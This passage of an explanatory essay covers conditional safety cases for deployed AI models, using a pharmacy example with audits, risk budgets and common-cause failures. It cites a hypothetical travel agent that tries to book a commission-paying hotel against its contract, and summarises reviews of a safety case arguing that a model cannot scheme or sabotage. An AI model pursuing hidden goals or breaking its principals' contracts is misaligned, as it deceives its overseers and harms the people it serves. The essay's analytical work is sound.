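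The other 95 per cent weren't necessarily breaking the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers with the same model can therefore have different duties, depending on how recruiters treat its score. The study uses the term "null compliance" for cases like these, in which outsiders can confirm that an employer complies but can't establish that it doesn't.

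The pharmacy's ban on prescribing has the same weakness. If the chain says its doctors only "consult" the answers, an auditor needs a rule for deciding when consulting becomes prescribing.

Later counts found few more audits. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported about 25 companies with published audits in September 2024 and no enforcement action. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every public audit they could find by early November 2024, 44 in all, and found audits for about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies.

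Employers have reasons to avoid an audit even if they expect to pass. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation, but a published audit that shows bias could support a much larger discrimination claim. A pharmacy chain might be similarly reluctant to keep a record of missed reviews, because a patient's lawyer could ask to see it. Nearly all the audits in *Null Compliance* reported that the less-selected group was chosen at least four-fifths as often as the most-selected one. A ratio below four-fifths is the usual warning sign of bias. This could mean that the tools are fair, or that employers with bad results kept them private.

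In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had particular trouble finding breaches when employers didn't disclose their use of AI, according to the comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that the city reviewed 32 companies and flagged one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible breaches at the same companies. The city has since promised to look for breaches more actively.

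### The chance of catching a violator

Suppose a provider audits 2 per cent of its deployers each year, chosen at random, and an audit detects a lasting breach 70 per cent of the time. A violator's chance of being caught in any year is 0.02 × 0.7, or 1.4 per cent. Over three years it is

1 − (1 − 0.014)³ ≈ 4.1%

Making audits more thorough would raise the chance only to 5.9 per cent, even if every audit detected every breach. More frequent audits alone wouldn't be enough either. If the state auditors were right about all 17 companies, the city's reviewers caught about 6 per cent of the breaches in the cases they reviewed. At that rate, a provider that audited every deployer every year would have only about a 17 per cent chance of catching a violator within three years.

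The risk of paying $1 million in damages would have to reach 20 per cent to match the pharmacy chain's $200,000 saving, and 4 per cent is far below that. With the 70 per cent audit, the provider would have to visit about 10 per cent of deployers each year to raise the risk to 20 per cent over three years.

Choosing whom to audit can make up for some of the shortfall. Suppose 500 of 10,000 deployers are violators, and the provider can afford 200 audits a year. Its risk score puts 1,000 deployers in a high-risk group that includes half of the violators.

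| How the provider spends 200 audits a year | Violators caught in the first year | Three-year chance for a violator in the high-risk group | Three-year chance for any other violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 7 | 4% | 4% |
| All on the high-risk group | 35 | 36% | 0% |
| 150 on the high-risk group, 50 on the rest | 27 | 28% | 1% |

Auditing only the high-risk group catches the most violators, but the other 250 are completely safe from audits once they know how the score works. The provider also cannot estimate how common breaches are overall. If 200 random audits find 7 breaches, and audits detect 70 per cent of breaches, the best estimate is that 5 per cent of deployers are violators, with a range of about 2 to 10 per cent. A provider that needs such a figure for its safety case has to keep some of its audits random.

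The score uses reasonable signals, such as unusual traffic, past breaches and a refusal to answer questions, but it would still put a chain in the low-risk group if its doctors prescribed from the model's answers and its requests looked like everyone else's. Export officials had better data and still chose poorly in some respects. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, none of the specialists interviewed had carried out a risk assessment, and one searched shipments from the past 12 months while another went back up to five years. The bureau rejected a recommendation to work out how many high-risk checks it needed, arguing that a target would make officers rush. The auditors replied that the bureau already set itself yearly targets.

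The provider can check a claim about one deployer more simply by auditing that deployer. If the provider initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the pharmacy chain isn't reviewing its flagged answers, and an audit with a 70 per cent detection rate and no false alarms finds nothing, that estimate falls to about 3 per cent. Random audits of other companies would change it far less.

### Contractual rights to inspect

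Government officers and city inspectors get their powers from the law or from agreements between states, whereas a model provider needs its deployer's consent, which in practice means a clause in the contract. AWS and Google reserve the power to look for breaches in retained traffic, but this isn't sufficient because the pharmacist's review doesn't appear in the traffic.

European data protection law offers a model for such a clause, but with the roles reversed. Under Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a company that processes personal data on a customer's behalf must allow the customer, or an auditor the customer appoints, to inspect it. If the provider processes questions from the pharmacy chain's customers on those terms, the chain can send auditors to the provider. The provider would need a separate clause to audit the chain.

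The clause should cover whatever the assumption depends on, such as review logs, filter settings and a sample of prescriptions. It should also specify how much notice the auditor gives, who pays, how the auditor protects patients' records and what happens if the chain refuses. Refusal was the largest single problem in Blue Lantern's cases. Facebook's order addresses a similar problem by cutting off developers who don't certify. A provider that hosts the model can also cut off access, but if the deployer already has the weights on its own servers, the provider can only sue.

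A right to audit is weak evidence if nobody uses it. A provider that relies on one in its safety case should quote the clause and state how many audits it carried out in the past year, how it chose the deployers and how many of them failed. Without this information, a reviewer can assume at most that the clause deters some violations.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The precedents fit the pharmacy's third and seventh assumptions well. Whether a filter is on and whether staff review flagged answers are facts about how a business works, much like the controls in the card standard. An inspector can find that the filter is switched off without understanding the model.

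The number of deployers is a greater difficulty. In the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, the Commerce Department bureau had 11 officers abroad and two travelling agents, and it completed nearly 1,500 checks a year, or at most about 115 per person. Studying a pharmacist's review queue takes longer than confirming that a machine is in the right factory, so an inspector could probably audit fewer deployers. If each inspector could audit 45 a year, a provider with 100,000 deployers would need about 220 inspectors to reach 10 per cent of them.

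Card companies have too many shops to check themselves, so they make each bank responsible for the shops whose payments it processes. Model providers could make cloud marketplaces similarly responsible for the deployers they supply, but the provider would then have to rely on the marketplace's account of its own checks. Deployers also change their systems far more often than a factory moves its machines, so an audit result goes out of date sooner.

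Auditors have a conflict of interest when the business they audit hires them. A business that takes cards usually hires its own assessor, a service company pays for its own SOC 2 report, and a New York employer chooses the auditor of its hiring tool. The New York law requires that the auditor have no financial stake in the employer or the result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. The provider could avoid this by choosing the auditor and paying from a fee charged to every deployer. Independent funding doesn't guarantee diligent work, though. Export officers have no such conflict, and they still left 23 checks undone.

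The lack of a common standard may be the hardest problem, because an auditor can't fail a business against a condition that nobody has defined. Even with a 24-hour deadline, "a pharmacist reviews the answers that the filter flags" doesn't specify how careful the review must be or how often it must succeed. The provider could write its own test, which might require pharmacists to catch at least 90 per cent of dangerous answers. To check this, an auditor could plant 30 realistic dangerous answers, making sure that none reaches a customer. The branch would pass if its pharmacists caught at least 24. A branch that catches 90 per cent of dangerous answers would fail this test less than 3 per cent of the time, and one that catches only 60 per cent would pass less than 2 per cent of the time.

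## What each kind of assumption can support in a safety argument

An audit that finds nothing can still leave the provider with a 3 per cent chance that the pharmacy chain is breaking an assumption. Whether that is low enough depends on how much harm the model does when the assumption is false:

total risk = (risk when the assumptions hold × probability that they hold) + (risk when they fail × probability that they fail)

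Suppose 1 conversation in 100,000 contains dangerous dosing advice when all seven assumptions hold, and 1 in 100 does when any of them fails. A reviewer is willing to accept a total of 2 in 100,000. If f is the probability of failure, the provider needs

0.00001 × (1 − f) + 0.01 × f ≤ 0.00002

which gives f ≤ 0.001. All seven assumptions therefore have to hold together in about 99.9 per cent of conversations. At that limit, only one conversation in a thousand falls outside the assumptions, but those conversations produce half of the dangerous answers.

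If the provider has no figure for the risk outside its assumptions, a cautious reviewer has to suppose that every such conversation goes wrong. The safety argument then holds only if the assumptions fail in at most 1 conversation in 100,000. Testing the model in conditions that the provider tells its customers to avoid can loosen this limit. If the tests show that at most 1 in 100 of those conversations goes wrong, the assumptions can fail a hundred times as often, in up to 1 conversation in 1,000.

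### The seven assumptions against the 99.9 per cent figure

| Assumption | Best evidence | Can it hold in 99.9% of conversations? |
|---|---|---|
| Tested temperature | The provider's server sets it | Yes, if the provider hosts the model |
| Approved system prompt | Exact match on every request, and a check of meaning for the rest of the request | Yes for the prompt itself, probably for the whole request if the chain is honest |
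| Output filter on | The provider's log, or an inspector's visit if the chain runs the filter | Yes with the log, doubtful with a visit |
| Adult users | An age check that leaves 1.1% minors | No |
| Familiar questions | A sample of past conversations | For past months at best |
| No prescribing | An audit that leaves a 3% doubt | No |
| Pharmacist's review | A random sample of 200 flagged answers | Yes, if the filter flags few answers |

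The answers in the first rows depend on who hosts the model. If the chain hosts the model and changes the configuration every 90 days on average, the provider would have to check it about every four hours to keep the uncovered time below 0.1 per cent.

The pharmacist's review matters only for flagged answers. If the filter flags 1 answer in 100, skipping a tenth of the reviews would affect only 0.1 per cent of conversations, and the auditor's sample would almost certainly expose a chain that did so. But flagged answers are more dangerous than average, so 1 in 100 may be too low an estimate of their failure rate.

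A single failure rate is too crude for the other assumptions as well. A teenager asking about hay fever tablets is less risky than a doctor prescribing from the model's answers. The provider can give each failure its own rate and add up the contributions. The budget below uses the rates from the earlier examples, plus an assumed rate of 1 in 10,000 conversations for text that contradicts the prompt and gets past the check of meaning.

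| Source of risk | How often | Dangerous answers when it happens | Contribution per 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | Nearly always | 1 in 100,000 | 1.00 |
| The user is a minor | 1.1% | 1 in 2,000 | 0.54 |
| Dosing questions rise from 1% to 5% of traffic | 5% chance | 3.2 more per 100,000 | 0.16 |
| Contradictory text gets past the check | 0.01% | 1 in 100 | 0.10 |

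These add up to 1.80, which leaves 0.20 for the filter, the reviews and the ban on prescribing. The assumption about adults missed the 99.9 per cent figure by a wide margin, but it now fits because the provider has measured how the model treats minors. The ban on prescribing doesn't fit, because a 3 per cent chance of prescribing, with a failure rate of 1 in 100, contributes 30 dangerous answers per 100,000, which is fifteen times the whole limit.

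That 3 per cent also differs from the share of minors, because some minors use the website every day, whereas a chain either lets its doctors prescribe or doesn't. Averaging the risk makes sense for a provider with hundreds of similar chains. But for the patients of one chain, the risk is either close to the limit or hundreds of times higher, and a reviewer who has to approve that chain may reasonably refuse to average the two.

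### From assumptions to parts of an argument

A checked assumption can enter the safety case as a claim with evidence. For example, the provider's log supports the claim that every answer in March came from the tested model at the tested temperature. The entry also needs the check's error rates and the date on which somebody has to repeat the check.

A partly checked assumption enters the safety argument as a probability with a bound, and the provider should calculate with the unfavourable end of the range. Suppose an auditor sends 100 teenagers through the chain's age check and 20 get in. The best estimate of the false-accept rate is 20 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval extends to about 29 per cent. At 29 per cent, minors contribute 0.79 dangerous answers per 100,000 instead of 0.54. The total is then 2.05, which exceeds the limit of 2 even without counting prescribing. A test with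 more teenagers would narrow the range and might bring the total back under the limit.

For an assumption that nobody can check well enough, the provider has four options.

The provider can drop the assumption about the ban on prescribing and argue from the worst case. It would then have to show that the total stays within 2 in 100,000 even if every doctor in the chain prescribes from the answers. If the model fails 1 time in 100, it would have to become 500 times safer in that use. It might be easier to change what the model does, for instance by having it show the relevant page of the leaflet without ever stating a dose.

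Ciliberto and colleagues describe a safety argument that makes no assumptions about intentions. In their example, a travel agency's AI agent books a family's trip under a contract that allows only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agent tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency commission. The program that checks the agent's proofs refuses the booking because the agent can't prove that the hotel qualifies, and this check requires no information about the commission. The scheme assigns each remaining assumption to a party that is responsible for it. The approach suits rules that people can state exactly, such as "rated at least 7", but not rules such as "medically sensible".

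The provider can also require the deployer to prove the assumption in its own safety case. The chain employs the doctors and holds the prescriptions, so it is well placed to show that nobody prescribes based on the model's answers. Its proof might be an independent auditor's comparison of prescriptions with the model's output. If the provider asks only for a signature, it has only a warranty, or the equivalent of the untested customer controls in a SOC 2 report.

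Passing assumptions on to a deployer works only if the deployer gets safety evidence it can use in its own argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* examines an invented robotics company that wants a frontier coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. Such a customer could use the component safety cases that the paper recommends, but frontier developers don't currently make them available. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing integrated AI systems, likewise finds that downstream businesses have poor means of examining the safety problems they inherit. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) notes that companies deploying language models in cars have minimal control over the models' technical design. A provider can fairly ask the pharmacy chain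 for evidence about its doctors, but not for evidence about why the model sometimes confuses milligrams with millilitres.

The remaining options are to watch for signs that the assumption is failing, with a response prepared in advance, or only to state the assumption as a condition of the claim.

### Load-bearing assumptions and signposts

Military planners have a method for relying on assumptions that nobody can verify. RAND, an American research institute, developed it while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead, and Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe it in five steps:

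1. Identify the important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would force significant changes to the plan. Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, his later book on the method, calls them "load-bearing".
2. Find out which of them are vulnerable. An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event within the planning period would make it false.
3. Define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly indicate a change in an assumption's vulnerability.
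4. Define shaping actions, which make the failure of an assumption less likely (or more likely, if the failure would be welcome).
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organisation for the failure. To find them, planners imagine a world in which the assumption has already failed and plan for that world.

Once planners have the results of the first two steps, they can take the last three in any order. According to RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), organisations can often trace unwelcome surprises to an assumption that their leaders had forgotten they were making.

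For the pharmacy's provider, the ban on prescribing is load-bearing, and it is vulnerable because the chain might open walk-in clinics next year. One signpost would be more than 25 questions typical of a doctor in 10,000 conversations. Signposts outside the traffic include job advertisements for prescribing doctors or a request from the chain to soften the clause. A shaping action would be to make the assistant's answers awkward to copy into a prescription. As a hedge, the provider could test a version of the model for clinicians now, so that it has something safer to offer if the clinics open.

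The provider also needs to decide in advance how it will respond to each signpost, by what deadline, and who will be in charge. For example, it could start sending all dosing questions to pharmacists within a week of seeing the signpost and continue until an inspector has visited the branches.

To estimate roughly how much the signposts help, suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the chain starts to prescribe at some point during the year. Without signposts, the prescribing would continue for half a year on average, so about 2.5 per cent of the year's conversations would fall outside the assumption. If the signposts catch 80 per cent of such changes and the provider responds within a week, the share drops to about 0.6 per cent, which is still six times what the 99.9 per cent figure allows. Responding faster would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from changes that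 the signposts miss. To meet the 99.9 per cent figure, the signposts would have to catch about 99.8 per cent of the changes.

Signposts are least reliable against a chain that hides what it is doing. Dewar and colleagues think the main difficulty is making sure that the signs are unambiguous and that nobody has produced them to mislead. They also write that the method is "not a panacea" and that nothing done in the short term can prove that it works. They judge it by whether planners find it useful, which is a much weaker standard than an error rate. A safety case can therefore cite signposts as a reason why a failure would be short, but it needs some other basis for claiming that a failure is unlikely.

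### Failures with a common cause

Suppose the provider relies on the approved prompt, the filter and the pharmacist's review, and a dangerous answer reaches a customer only if all three are missing. Each is missing 5 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all three are missing in 0.05³ of conversations, or 0.0125 per cent, which is well within the 0.1 per cent allowance. But a deployer acting in bad faith might change the prompt, switch off the filter and cancel the reviews on the same day. All three could then be missing up to 5 per cent of the time, which is 400 times the rate under independence and 50 times the allowance.

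A few bad-faith deployers are enough to cause this. If 2 per cent of chains deliberately break all three conditions, and the conditions fail independently in the rest at a rate that brings each condition's overall failure rate to 5 per cent, all three fail together in about 2 per cent of chains. Almost none of those joint failures are accidental.

Safety engineers call this a common cause failure. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give a flood and a loss of cooling as examples from older industries. In AI they worry most about shared training data, since two supposedly different models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations. If a provider builds its filter by fine-tuning the pharmacy's own model, a misspelt question about a baby's dose may confuse both. Common cause failures can affect honest deployers too. A software update can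 replace the prompt and disconnect the filter at the same time, and a flu epidemic can bring in unfamiliar questions just when the pharmacists are too busy to review the answers.

Overlapping failures have the opposite effect when the provider needs every assumption to hold. If each of three assumptions fails in 5 per cent of conversations, at least one fails in about 14.3 per cent of conversations if they are independent, but in only 5 per cent if they always fail together. Multiplying probabilities as if failures were independent can therefore make a safety case look too strong when any one safeguard would be enough, and too weak when all of them are necessary.

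A provider can avoid the multiplication by using bounds that hold however the failures overlap. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, give one for three contracts that hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃:

probability that all three hold ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If three assumptions each hold 95 per cent of the time, all three hold together at least 85 per cent of the time. The paper gives a second lower bound that adds back the probabilities of each pair failing together, but this bound can be too high. For example, if one deployer breaks all three assumptions at once 5 per cent of the time and they otherwise hold, the formula gives 100 per cent, when the true figure is 95. Subtracting the probability that all three fail together corrects the error.

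Organising the budget by cause may be more useful. "The chain acts in bad faith" would then have its own line, with a probability of perhaps 2 per cent and a failure rate of 1 in 100. That line alone comes to 20 dangerous answers per 100,000, ten times the limit. A provider that spread the same risk over seven separate assumptions might never notice it.

### Can a provider argue safety without knowing the use?

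Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case must cover a system in a given context, from early development to decommissioning. They criticise AI developers' safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that a test flight without a crash wouldn't be enough to show that it is safe. Lee and colleagues agree that context matters because the surrounding system can materially alter the risk.

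McDermid and colleagues make the same point with a humanoid robot. In a care home, it handles frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force of its grip. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they come near. McDermid and colleagues are also sceptical about the car industry's "safety elements out of context". One of them advised on a flat electric motor that might drive all the wheels, only the rear wheels, or some other combination. Analysing every possible layout was harder than analysing one real design. A foundation model has far more possible uses than the motor had possible layouts.

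Buhl and colleagues also tie a safety case to a context, but their sketch works even with a context as broad as access for anyone with a free online account. Its very strict objective is that the model must have less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. If the failure of an assumption about users raised that chance to 1 in 1,000, the assumption could fail with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, and no identity check is nearly that reliable. The sketch avoids relying on such an assumption by making a worst-case argument that the model couldn't cause such an event whoever used it.

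The two camps disagree less than their papers suggest. When a provider can show that its model is incapable of some harm, a broad context is enough because the uses hardly matter. When the model is capable of the harm, as with dosing advice, Feakins and McDermid are right that nobody can quantify the risk without knowing the use. The provider's work is still useful in that case, and McDermid and colleagues want downstream engineers to learn from model testing which types of failure to look for. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) treats the argument about a general-purpose model as one module of a larger case that also covers the system around it and the ethical trade-offs. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) applies that structure to closed models in safety-critical products and warns that the way companies develop such models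 can exceed the limits of established assurance methods.

Bensalem and colleagues propose using probabilities to combine the modules' guarantees. In their example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18. One layer checks the plan against the instructions and the rules, another checks whether the robot is certified for the conditions in the building, and the last controls its movements. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. The probability that all three guarantees hold is the probability that the first holds, times the probability that the second holds given the first, times the probability that the third holds given the first two. This formula is exact even if the layers are not independent, because each factor takes the earlier layers into account.

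For a pharmacy, the provider could estimate the probability that the configuration is right, then the probability that the user is an adult given the right configuration, and so on. These probabilities are hard to estimate because the steps an AI agent takes depend on one another, so ordinary statistics don't apply, and every estimate must be redone for each new version of the model. Bensalem and colleagues also want guarantees that weaken gradually when an assumption is slightly wrong, but they admit that nobody yet has a suitable way to measure "slightly" for language. No earlier layer supplies the chain's first assumption, that the request is authorised. The robot can check whether the caregiver is allowed to give instructions, but not whether she means well.

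### The objection that conditions hide risk

One objection to conditional claims is that a provider can improve its figures just by adding conditions. The model that fails almost only on questions about infants gives 5 dangerous answers per million conversations overall. If the provider adds an eighth assumption, that customers don't ask about infants, the claimed rate falls almost to zero. But parents keep asking, so the website still produces 5 dangerous answers per million conversations. Those answers are now counted in the second term of the risk formula, which the provider doesn't publish, instead of the first.

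Safety documents in other industries have gone wrong in a related way. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision. Habli and colleagues recall that the review into the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan found this problem. A long list of conditions makes the problem more likely, because everyone can sign the document when its difficult parts are someone else's responsibility.

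The defence of writing conditions down is that every safety claim has them, even if they go unstated. If a provider deleted "nobody may prescribe" from its safety case, prescribing would be no safer. Writing the condition down at least warns others in the deployment chain and gives auditors something to test.

Each argument is right about a different claim. A provider that states only "at most 1 dangerous answer in 100,000, provided that nobody prescribes" does hide risk, because readers will remember the number and forget the condition. The provider hides much less if it adds that the rate may reach 1 in 100 when doctors do prescribe, and that it has no good evidence on whether they do. Readers can then estimate for themselves how likely prescribing is and calculate the overall rate. A hospital that knows its doctors never use the website will get a much lower rate than a chain that is about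 to open clinics.

Somebody also has to own the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues describe the usual practice in safety engineering, in which a named risk owner documents the residual risk and decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. In Britain the test is whether the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. A bare condition has no owner, because the provider considers prescribing to be outside its claim, the chain may never have read the claim, and the patient can't find out what either of them assumed. If the chain won't accept ownership of the risk in writing, the provider has a good reason not to supply the chain.

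### What reviewers found in published safety cases

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model argues that the model isn't able to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports what six outside reviewers found after working on it for about a day a week over three months. They praised the case as unusually explicit compared with other companies' public justifications. Most of their complaints about its scope were about things that it left undefined:

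- The case doesn't say what counts as "severe harm", so the reviewers had to adopt a definition of their own, such as losses above $1 billion.
- It gives no description of the system, so it is unclear whether the claim covers the model alone or also its tools, memory and safeguards.
- It applies to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.
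- It doesn't justify how long the claim stays valid, although the company is working to improve some of the abilities whose absence the argument depends on.

The missing details concern two categories from the pharmacy example, the configuration and the user population. Google DeepMind could have checked these conditions more easily than almost any other provider, because it develops the model and its parent company runs the model and employs the users. It may have done so privately. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the case had informed a real release decision or was only a research exercise.

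The reviewers also disputed the argument's assumption that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. They cited the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 and a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. The CrowdStrike crash is a good counterexample, with estimated losses of $2 billion in the UK alone, but Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion. Both were accidents, so they show that ordinary controls can miss one harmful change, but they are weaker evidence of whether those controls would stop a long campaign of sabotage.

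Company-wide safety policies are vaguer still. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best policy on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent. The scores involve judgement and cover only what the companies had written down, and a company may do more or less in practice than its policy promises.

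Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which is the most important result for a risk budget. The policies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable threshold. The pharmacy's figure of 99.9 per cent came from a limit of 2 in 100,000. Without such a limit, nobody can work out how often an assumption may fail, or judge whether 1.1 per cent of minors is too many, however accurately that figure is measured.
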